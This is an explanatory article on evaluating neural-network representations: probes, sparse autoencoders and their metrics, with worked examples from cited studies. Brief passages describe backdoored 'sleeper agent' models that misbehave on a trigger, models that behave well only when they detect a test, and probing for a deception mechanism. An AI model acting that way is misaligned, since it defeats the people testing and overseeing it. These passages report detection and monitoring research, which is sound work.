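# How interpretability research judges the quality of learned representations

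## What a learned representation is and why its quality is hard to measure

Interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. A network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, by computing long lists of numbers in a series of layers. Its designers choose the training procedure but not what the numbers come to represent, and the numbers have no labels. Researchers therefore look for patterns in them that match something a person can recognise, for example that a text is in French or that a knight stands on a certain square of a chessboard. Safety motivates much of this work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that might expose dangerous behaviour that tests of a model's outputs miss. There are several methods for finding such patterns, and researchers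 need a way to score the results to choose between them.

### Activations and directions

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one position in its input. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studies two small language models, one for chess and one for the board game Othello. Each has eight layers, and each activation holds 512 numbers. Their training data contained written lists of moves but no boards. Even so, the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, which would be hard without some record of where the pieces stand. The model's representation of the board is the way its activations encode such a record.

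In the simplest arrangement, each of the 512 numbers would have its own meaning. Researchers call the unit that produces one of these numbers a neuron, and neurons in language models rarely have a single meaning. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

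Most current work looks for directions instead. An activation of 512 numbers is a point in a space of 512 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among all the numbers. Researchers measure how strongly an activation points along a direction by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, recall a famous example from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as if gender had its own direction.

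The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases to the claim that concepts correspond to directions. Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that works in some settings and list counterexamples. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear (2024)* proposes that some features occupy several dimensions and do not break down into independent single directions. A method that looks only for single directions will either split such a feature into pieces or miss it.

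### More concepts than dimensions

A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs to represent far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks fit in more concepts by using directions that are almost at right angles. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

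Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a very small network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the points of a pentagon. Fitting in more features than dimensions causes interference, because measuring along one direction also picks up a little of every active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

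*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two concepts share a single number. The first adds 1 when present, and the second subtracts 1. A decoder that treats positive values as the first concept and negative values as the second is wrong only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. If each concept appears independently in 1% of inputs, this decoder accounts for about 99% of the variation in each. A linear decoder, which can only rescale the number and add a constant, accounts for exactly half, however rare the concepts are.

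Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are consistent with it but do not prove it, because they can have other causes. Shi and colleagues point out that if two concepts each align with a different neuron, rotating both concept directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both concepts, even though the directions remain orthogonal and no information is lost.

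### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers evaluate three kinds of object, and a result for one does not carry over to the others. For raw activations, they ask whether the network has encoded some information and how accessible it is. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict one property, and researchers judge the single direction it finds by whether that direction picks out the property and nothing else. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces thousands of directions at once without labels, so researchers have to judge the whole set as well as the individual directions.

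An SAE is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Write x for the activation. The encoder computes a list h, with one value for each direction in the collection:

h = ReLU(E x + b)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights, b is a list of learned constants, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

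x̂ = D h + c

Each column of the matrix D is one of the learned directions, and c is a constant offset. A latent is one unit of the SAE: a value in h together with its column in D. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small, on average, over a large set of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second term penalizes active latents, with a weight λ that the researcher sets. A larger λ gives sparser descriptions and worse reconstructions.

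Suppose the activation is (3, 4, 2) and the SAE has four latents with the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0.8, −0.6, 0) and (−0.6, 0, −0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, which gives 5, 2, 0 and −3.4, and subtracts 0.5 from each. After the ReLU, h is (4.5, 1.5, 0, 0), so only two latents are active. With no offset, the decoder returns 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 0, 1) = (2.7, 3.6, 1.5). The squared error is 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.5, the penalty with λ = 1 is 4.5 + 1.5 = 6, and the loss is 6.5.

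The values 5 and 2 would have rebuilt the activation perfectly, but at a loss of 7. The penalty therefore pulls latent values below their correct size, an effect called shrinkage. An SAE could also cut the penalty in half without changing the reconstruction, by halving every value in h and doubling the length of every column in D. Designers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each column at 1, as in the example.

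The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active at once. For the single activation above, the count is 2. Training on L0 directly does not work well because a small change in a latent's value almost never changes the count, so the count can't guide training. Training uses the sum of the values instead. Real SAEs are far larger than the example. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents on activations of 512 numbers each.

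### The missing answer key

An SAE can reach a low loss without giving a useful description. Suppose that in the example the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) stands for "this text is French" and (0, 0, 1) for "this is a question". An SAE could instead learn one latent that points along (3, 4, 2). It would reconstruct the activation perfectly with a single value of about 5.4, for a loss of about 5.4 and an L0 of 1. Both numbers are lower than before, but the description is worse because the two concepts have merged into one latent. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe the extreme case in *SAEBench*, where an SAE with unlimited latents and an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly without explaining any of them.

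Researchers cannot compare an SAE's latents with the features that the network really uses because, as Chanin (2026) notes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, the "true features" of a language model are unknown. According to the same paper, the field relies instead on proxy metrics, which measure something else in the hope that it tracks the property of interest. The problem affects the whole method as well as comparisons between its variants. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that without ground truth it is difficult to tell whether SAEs recover meaningful representations at all.

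Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a feature, so more effort alone would not produce the list of features. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and found a fault in each. Under the first, any function of the input is a feature, even an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car". Under the second, only properties that people understand are features, but a protein-folding model may rely on a chemical structure that chemists have not yet described. They preferred the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

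Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare evaluating AI systems to measuring ideology or democracy, which social scientists have long done without directly observable, universally agreed labels to check their results against. They discuss the capabilities and behaviour of whole systems, but the comparison also applies to features.

Researchers can partly work around this problem by generating artificial activations from directions they choose, as in *SynthSAEBench (2026)*, and then checking whether an SAE finds those directions. They can also use board games, whose rules exactly define properties such as "there is a knight on f3". But researchers can only list the properties they think of, and a chess model may well use other concepts.

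### Poor representation or poor reading

A low score can mean that the network represents the concept badly or that the method reads it badly. The chess model shows how to separate these explanations and where the separation fails. Karvonen and colleagues took a list of statements about which piece stands on which square and found the SAE latent that best detected each one. They scored each detection from 0 to 1 with the F1 measure, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, and called the average score "coverage".

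| What the researchers tested | Best average F1 on chess piece positions |
|---|---|
| SAE latents, network with random weights | 0.11 |
| SAE latents, trained network | 0.48 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 |

The probes recover piece positions almost perfectly from the same layer, so the score of 0.48 does not mean that the network represents the board imprecisely. The shortfall lies in the SAE, or at least in the rule of matching one latent to one property.

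Tactical concepts are harder to diagnose. For forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, the best latent reached 0.38 and the probe 0.68. For pins, where a piece cannot move without exposing its king, the figures were 0.33 and 0.67. A low probe score is less conclusive than a high one, because the network may have only a rough notion of a fork, or it may have a good one in a form that a linear probe cannot read, as with the two concepts that share one number. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the model probably does not represent these properties linearly, and that only further experiments could show whether it represents them at all.

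The same ambiguity matters for safety. If researchers search an SAE's latents for signs of deception and find none, the network may still contain a deception mechanism that the SAE left out. According to Barez and colleagues, such a result shows only that the search did not find the mechanism in the substitute model.

### Criteria, metrics and benchmarks

Arguments about quality often confuse the property someone wants with the number someone reports. A criterion is the property, such as "people can understand the latents". A metric is a number meant to measure it, such as how often a language model correctly predicts when a latent is active from a description of that latent. A benchmark combines fixed data with one or more metrics so that different groups can compare their methods on equal terms. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*,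 add that the data and metrics become a benchmark when a research community adopts them as a shared framework. They use the term construct validity for how well the data and metrics represent what they are supposed to. Consistent results from a metric do not guarantee construct validity.

Keeping the terms separate also makes it easier to see what researchers disagree about. Two researchers may agree that latents should be understandable but disagree about whether a language model's predictions measure that. Or they may accept the measurement but disagree about whether understandability matters for the task. Wallach and colleagues call the first debate operational and the second conceptual, and argue for having them separately.

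Seven criteria recur in work on learned representations, and improving one can make another worse. Decodability is how easily a simple reader, usually a probe, can recover a named property from the activations. Fidelity is how closely a substitute, such as an SAE's reconstruction, reproduces the original activations or outputs. A latent is readable if a person or a language model can describe what it responds to and predict when it will be active. Causal use means that the network relies on the representation, so that changing it changes the output in the expected way. A disentangled representation encodes separate concepts in separate parts, and editing one doesn't change the others. Robustness is getting the same result when something irrelevant changes, such as the random seed of a training run or the wording of a prompt. Adaptability is staying useful, with little extra work, when the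 task, the subject matter or the model changes.

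## What probe accuracy measures and how it misleads

Probing is one of the most widely used tools for studying activations, and it produces a single accuracy score that is easy to misinterpret. High accuracy shows that a classifier can predict some property from the activations. It does not show how much of the computation the classifier did itself, whether the network uses the information, or whether the classifier learned the intended property or something correlated with it. Most of the checks for these problems date from 2019 and 2020, when researchers were probing much smaller language models for grammar.

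### Training a probe

Researchers run sentences through the network without changing its weights and save the activation at one layer for every word. They attach a label to each activation, usually one that human annotators have already supplied. In part-of-speech tagging, which was the standard test case, the labels are noun, verb and so on. The researchers then train a small classifier, called a probe, on part of the data to predict the label from the activation alone. The probe's accuracy is the share of labels it predicts correctly on sentences that were not in its training data.

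The simplest probe is linear. For an activation x it computes

s = W x + b

where W holds one row of learned weights for each possible label and b holds one learned constant for each. The prediction is the label with the highest score in s. A multilayer probe puts one or more layers of ReLU units in between, which lets it find patterns that no weighted sum can separate. A thorough study repeats the training for every combination of representation, task, probe type and setting, as Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, point out. Twelve layers, three tasks, two probe types and fifty settings already require 3,600 probes.

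Probe accuracy means little without a baseline. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) trained one linear probe to label names of people, places and organisations and another to detect where phrases begin. The name probe scored 93.5% and the phrase probe 85.1%. But most words are not names, so always guessing the most common label would score 86.1% on the name task, compared with 59.3% on the phrase task. The phrase probe therefore improved on guessing by 26 points and the name probe by only 7. Some studies avoid this problem by reporting AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 however common each label is, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

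### When the probe learns the task itself

The activation for a word usually reveals which word it is. A probe with enough weights can therefore learn to label parts of speech by memorising a tag for each word, such as noun for "dog" and determiner for "the". Since most words nearly always take the same tag, such a probe will score well even if the network doesn't represent parts of speech.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test of how well a probe can memorise tags for individual words. The probes were trained on activations from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might be tagged as a past-tense verb in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them on new sentences only by recognising each word and recalling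 its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large multilayer probe are almost tied on real tags, at 97.2% and 97.3%. Subtracting their accuracy on arbitrary control tags, 71.2% and 92.8%, gives a selectivity of 26.0 for the linear probe and 4.5 for the multilayer one. The large probe learns arbitrary tags nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

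Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity may simply be easier to read from the first layer, and they left open which layer represents parts of speech better.

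Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised its answers, but doesn't prove that it did. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a multilayer probe scored 92.3% and a simpler one 89.0%. The multilayer probe's selectivity was −0.7 because it scored higher on the random version of the task. Its 3.3-point advantage over the simpler probe may still reflect real grammatical information in a form that the simpler probe could not extract.

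Another problem is that the control score, which is supposed to measure the probe, also depends on the representation. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found this in *Probing via Prompting* when they gave the same kind of random tags to probes on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The linear probe's control accuracy was 48.8% on the trained network and 35.8% on the random one. The multilayer probe's was 69.6% and 45.7%. Since the probes were the same, the difference must come from the activations.

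In the same experiments, two checks contradicted each other. Li and colleagues also tested a method without a separate classifier, in which they trained a short prefix that makes GPT-2 itself output the tag. This method had the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.8, which suggests that it learns a lot on its own. But on the random network it reached only 13.1% accuracy on real tags, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while the multilayer probe reached 47.9%. By that check, the prefix method learns the least on its own. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing probes on one representation than for comparing representations, such as ELMo's two layers.

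### Why information is the wrong quantity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the premise behind control tasks. If the aim is to find out how much information activations carry about a property, the natural measure is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the tag T before seeing the activation R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. For English tags, H(T) was 3.61 bits, and the best probe on BERT, another language model from 2018, left 0.23 bits. A better probe might leave less, so any probe gives only a lower bound on the information R carries about T. The most accurate probe gives the tightest bound, however large the probe is. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the probe read the representation or learned the task.

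The next step of the argument is an objection to probing as a whole. A network computes its activations from the sentence, and processing cannot add information about the tags, so the activations contain at most as much of it as the sentence does. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, which is almost certain for lists of real numbers, one could in principle recover the sentence from the activations, so they also contain at least as much. The two amounts are therefore equal, and the proof does not require a well-trained network. In the chess model, for example, the list of moves already determines where every piece stands, so the probes that recovered the board found no information that the input lacked.

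Training can change how hard the information is to extract. This difficulty affected Pimentel and colleagues' own estimates when they compared BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. In English, BERT left 0.16 bits less uncertainty about the tag than fastText did, or 4.4% of the total. In six of the eleven languages they tested, BERT appeared to contain no more information than fastText, and sometimes less. A negative difference is impossible in theory. It arose because the probes, with limited training data, could not extract all the information.

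*Information-theoretic probing for linguistic structure* (2020) concluded that researchers should measure ease of extraction, which nobody had yet properly defined. It also favoured controls that simplify the representation over controls that randomise the labels. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) replied that the two kinds are equivalent as long as the control is random. This equivalence does little to define ease of extraction, which requires a measure of effort.

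### Measuring effort by description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes measuring the minimum number of bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The easier the labels are to predict from the activations, the fewer bits it takes.

In the online version of the code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. Bob can't predict anything at first, so the first block costs the full price. After each block both of them train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. The total length is

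L = t₁ log₂ K − log₂ p₁(block 2) − log₂ p₂(block 3) − … − log₂ pₛ₋₁(block S)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels and S is the number of blocks. The term p₁(block 2) is the probability that a probe trained on block 1 gives to the correct labels in block 2, and so on.

Suppose the labels for eight words, each a noun or a verb, are sent in blocks of two, two and four. The first block takes 2 × log₂ 2 = 2 bits. If the probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.8 after two examples and 0.95 after four, the second block takes 2 × 0.32 = 0.64 bits and the third 4 × 0.07 = 0.30 bits, for a total of 2.94. With a representation that makes the labels harder to learn, the probe might still give each label a probability of 0.5 after two examples and reach 0.8 only after four. The total would then be 2 + 2 + 1.29 = 5.29 bits. Both probes might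 reach the same accuracy with enough data, but the second needs more examples to get there, which makes its code longer.

Voita and Titov applied the method to Hewitt and Liang's data, with a multilayer probe that had very low selectivity.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags (%) | Code length, real / random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors without context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
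| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 1, probe accuracy is less than six points higher for the real tags than for the random tags, but encoding the random tags takes more than five times as many bits. At layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random tags, but the real tags still have a shorter code length. These results held across ten probe sizes and depths, so researchers don't have to search for a selective probe first.

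The length of the online code still depends on the probe and training procedure that Alice and Bob agree on. The variational code, a second version, counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights as well as the labels. It gave similar results, with 85 and 470 kilobits at layer 1, but its length depends on a prior assumption about which weights are likely.

### Accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) objected to that dependence on a prior and preferred to keep accuracy and complexity separate. They train many probes on the same representation and plot each one's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes form a frontier. For linear probes, one measure of complexity is the rank of W, the number of independent directions the probe reads. Another is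 the nuclear norm, a continuous substitute for the rank. A third measure, which works for any kind of probe, is how many shuffled labels the probe can memorise when trained on them.

The area under the frontier summarises a representation in one number. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1 and two probes are optimal, one with complexity 0.2 and accuracy 0.6, the other with complexity 0.6 and accuracy 0.9. The area is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.6. The paper recommends showing the curves as well, because a single number again hides the trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

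Both extremes of the plot give absurd answers. If only accuracy counts, the earlier proof applies and the result describes the sentences instead of the network. When representations are judged on simplicity alone, the best-scoring one is a one-hot code, a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the word's place in the dictionary. It scores well because word identity is the most useful single fact for tagging, and a one-hot code represents it explicitly.

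Even with both measures, fastText sometimes beat BERT on simple tagging tasks. The paper attributes this to the tasks, which need little context. When the probes had to predict the whole grammatical tree of a sentence, the models that use context did far better than fastText. So a representation can also score poorly because the task is too easy to reveal its advantage.

### Limiting the probe to k latents

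Another way to restrict a probe is to limit how many inputs it uses, which is called sparse probing. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) applied this to the neurons of language models, and researchers now also apply it to SAEs. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier trained on only k of an SAE's thousands of latents, for example the k whose average values differ most between texts with and without the concept.

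The score at k = 1 measures how well a single latent stands for the concept. Suppose half the texts in a test are French, split equally between news and dialogue, and one latent is active on all the French news and another on all the French dialogue. A probe on the best single latent classifies all the non-French texts correctly but misses half the French ones, so it scores 75%. At k = 2 the probe scores 100%. An unrestricted probe would also score 100%, so its score would not reveal that the SAE had split French between two latents. The chess comparison in the previous section was close to a test with k = 1, since it matched each property to its best latent.

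A k-sparse probe uses only k latents, so it has few weights and can memorise little of a vocabulary. It can still overfit because those k latents are chosen from thousands, and with few labelled examples some latent will match the labels by luck. Researchers therefore have to choose the latents using only the training data, and even then the scores are noisy.

### Information that the network does not use

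A network may ignore a property even if it is easy to extract. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained one network on only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense carried no information about the answer. They trained a second network on the same number of ordinary pairs. The researchers then probed both networks for tense, using a separate set of sentences.

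The probe for tense scored 82.8% on the network whose task did not require tense and 82.9% on the network whose task did. Guessing would give 50%. When the property was whether the subject was singular or plural, the corresponding scores were 78.8% and 79.5%. Memorised words cannot explain these scores, because the probes' training and test sentences used different words for the property being probed.

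Much of the information came from the word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% in a network of the same type, which is still above chance. In experiments with artificial data, networks also encoded features that the researchers had scattered through the input as noise. These networks were small and of a type that has since gone out of use, but a single counterexample is enough to show that probe accuracy alone cannot establish that a network uses the information it encodes.

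Elazar and colleagues tested use directly by deleting the information and measuring the damage, a method they call amnesic probing. They train a linear probe for the property and remove the direction it found from every activation. For a single direction w, the new activation is

x′ = x − (x · w / ‖w‖²) w

With the activation x = (3, 4, 2) and the "French" direction w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the previous section, x · w is 5 and w has length 1. Subtracting 5w from x gives (3, 4, 2) − (3, 4, 0) = (0, 0, 2), and a probe along w now outputs zero. A new probe may find the property along another direction, so researchers repeat the step until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

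Deleting many directions would harm a network whatever they encoded, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. They measured how often BERT, whose activations hold 768 numbers, still predicted the right word. Accuracy before any removal was about 94% because the word was visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after random removal (%) | Word prediction after removing the property (%) |
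|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Coarse parts of speech and phrase starts show the clearest contrast. Probes predict both accurately, but removing part-of-speech information lowers BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, far more than the random control does, while removing phrase-start information does not lower it. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the size of the drop.

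The drop from 94% to 7% is weaker evidence for grammatical relations than it appears, because removing 738 random directions out of 768 lowers accuracy almost as much. In another check, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its last step. Word prediction recovered almost completely for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the removal had also taken out other information.

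The result for phrase boundaries applies only to BERT's last layer, and the network may have used the boundaries in earlier layers. Barez and colleagues add that unchanged behaviour does not prove that information is unused, because the network may hold a second copy of it or produce the same output in another way.

### Labels that track something easier

In many data sets, the intended property occurs together with a simpler one, and a probe can score perfectly by detecting only the simpler one. Control tasks and description length offer little protection against this, because a shortcut that is easy to decode also produces high selectivity and a short code.

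Evaluation awareness is a recent example that matters for safety, because a model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only during tests. Researchers have trained probes to detect whether a model's activations distinguish the two, usually by contrasting benchmark questions with ordinary user requests. These also differ in format, since benchmark questions have multiple-choice options and fixed templates. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026), a study of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, separated purpose from format by adding the two missing combinations: user requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a set of test dialogues as a stand-in for tests in conversational form.

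| Prompts | Called "evaluation" by the usual probe (%) | Called "evaluation" by a probe trained on all four kinds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Tests in conversational form | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests in conversational form | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The usual probe had learned the format. It flagged 94.5% of the rewritten user requests and missed every conversational test. Rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone without a template had almost no effect, and Devbunova had matched the lengths of the original prompts, so neither tone nor length explains the result. Training a second probe on all four combinations fixed most of the errors, but its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so it may have learned to recognise those sources. The experiment shows that earlier probe results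 were poor evidence of evaluation awareness, but it doesn't show whether the model has it.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts written to match in task, style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair presents the task as a user's request and the other as a test. The matching removes format as a cue, although a probe could still react to words such as "benchmark" in the test versions. The paper then evaluates the probe on four unrelated data sets.

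Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, uses simple arithmetic to show why accuracy cannot reveal whether a probe mixes its target concept with another. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be the same for the food. One probe for service outputs T, and another outputs T + 0.5N. The second gives 1 or 1.5 to reviews that praise the service and 0 or 0.5 to the rest. Both probes therefore rank every review that praises the service above every review that criticises it, so both have an AUROC of 1. But only the second probe's output changes when someone rewrites the comment about the food from praise to criticism.

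Real probes behave the same way. Klein trained many probes on two language models, using data in which the two attributes agreed 90% of the time. On one model, nine probes for service were statistically tied with the best. Editing only the opinion about the food moved their scores by 54% to 83% of the gap between the scores for good and bad service. For 65 tied probes that distinguished surgeons from nurses in short biographies, changing the person's gender moved the scores by 9% to 42% of the gap between the two professions.

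The cause was mainly the training data. First-person writing is unrelated to sentiment in ordinary product reviews. When Klein built a correlation between the two into the training set, the probes picked it up at least as strongly as they did negation, which does correlate with negative reviews. Most of the effect disappeared when the training data was balanced.

When balanced data are unavailable, Klein proposes labeling the unwanted attribute in a development set and choosing the probe that does best on examples where that attribute and the target attribute disagree. This protects only against labeled attributes. When the candidates included probes from which Klein had removed the unwanted attribute, this method cut the average effect of gender on one model from 22% of the gap to 3%, and AUROC fell by only 0.002.

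### Controls in current studies

Recent studies still use control tasks, but often in a form that tests something else. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffles the labels of individual examples. On 13 language models, its three-way probes scored between 69% and 91% with real labels and about 33%, or chance, with shuffled ones. Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word a fixed label, whereas this one doesn't. Nothing that a probe memorises can help on new examples, so even a very large probe should fall to chance. The check can expose a leak between training and test data, but it can't show whether the probe relies on memorised words or on a confound.

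A control is more informative if it preserves the shortcut a probe is suspected of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. The paper's control shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on the other, which is good evidence that they use information besides position.

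Some authors instead remove the shortcut from the data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count letters, uses different words in the training and test sets and argues that this makes a control task unnecessary. The probe then can't succeed on the test set by memorising words, but it could still rely on a confound that both sets share.

Another check is to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the text and nothing from the network. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this with a classifier given only counts of short letter sequences. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) report that their probes for malicious requests scored above 98% on familiar data, but a classifier based on word counts mostly scored above 95%. When a classifier does nearly as well from the text alone, the probe's accuracy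 is weak evidence about what the network has computed.

Barez and colleagues recommend using control baselines and the simplest probe that works, and reporting results for all layers and for several random seeds and data splits. They treat a successful probe as a hypothesis about the network that should be tested by intervention.

A probe can be useful for monitoring even if the network does not use the direction the probe reads. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2024 on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The researchers subtracted the average activation for "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" from the average for "yes" answers. The resulting direction separated triggered from normal behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although the examples used to find it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The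 two sets of activations were so far apart that many other directions would also have separated them.

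## Reconstruction and readability scores

Unlike probes, reconstruction and readability scores don't require labelled examples of a concept the researcher already has in mind, so researchers can compute them for an SAE with thousands of latents whose meanings nobody knows yet. Reconstruction scores measure how closely the SAE's output matches the original activations, or how well the network still works when that output replaces them. Readability scores measure whether a short description of a latent predicts when the latent will be active. High scores of both kinds are weak evidence that an SAE has found the features the network uses, because SAEs can score nearly as well when researchers randomise the network or freeze parts of the SAE at random values.

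### Explained variance

The most common reconstruction score compares the SAE with a very crude substitute that replaces every activation with the average one:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x is an activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and using x̄ as the reconstruction scores 0. An SAE that does worse than x̄ gets a negative score.

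Some software computes the ratio for each activation separately and then averages the ratios, which gives more weight to activations close to the average. Suppose one activation has a squared distance of 100 from the average and a squared error of 10, while another has a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 0.5. The formula above gives 1 − 10.5/101 = 0.90. Averaging the two ratios, 0.1 and 0.5, gives 1 − 0.3 = 0.70. Scores from two papers are comparable only if both use the same formula.

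The scale of each coordinate also matters. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, study the last step of a network, which turns activations into output scores. If this step multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first direction adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the output scores as an equal error in the second. Xiao and Wilson trained SAEs on artificial data with known features, with and without this kind of scaling. Undoing the scaling raised the average match between learned and true directions from 0.506 to 0.913 (where 1 is a perfect match) when the features came from the unscaled space, but lowered it from 0.836 to 0.482 when they came from the scaled space. Changing the scale loses no information, but it changes which errors the SAE's training penalizes most, and nobody knows which scale suits the features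 of a real network.

### Loss recovered

Some reconstruction errors may affect the network's output while others of the same size do not. Researchers therefore also replace x with its reconstruction x̂, run the rest of the network, and measure how well it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They measure this with the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token. A lower loss means better predictions.

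Many papers report the result as a share of the damage done by replacing the activation with zeros:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original)

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the activation zeroed is 12, and the loss with the SAE inserted is 2.5. The SAE then recovers 1 − 0.5/10 = 95% of the loss. But the loss is still 0.5 higher than the original, so the network typically gives the correct token only about 61% of the probability it gave before (e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61).

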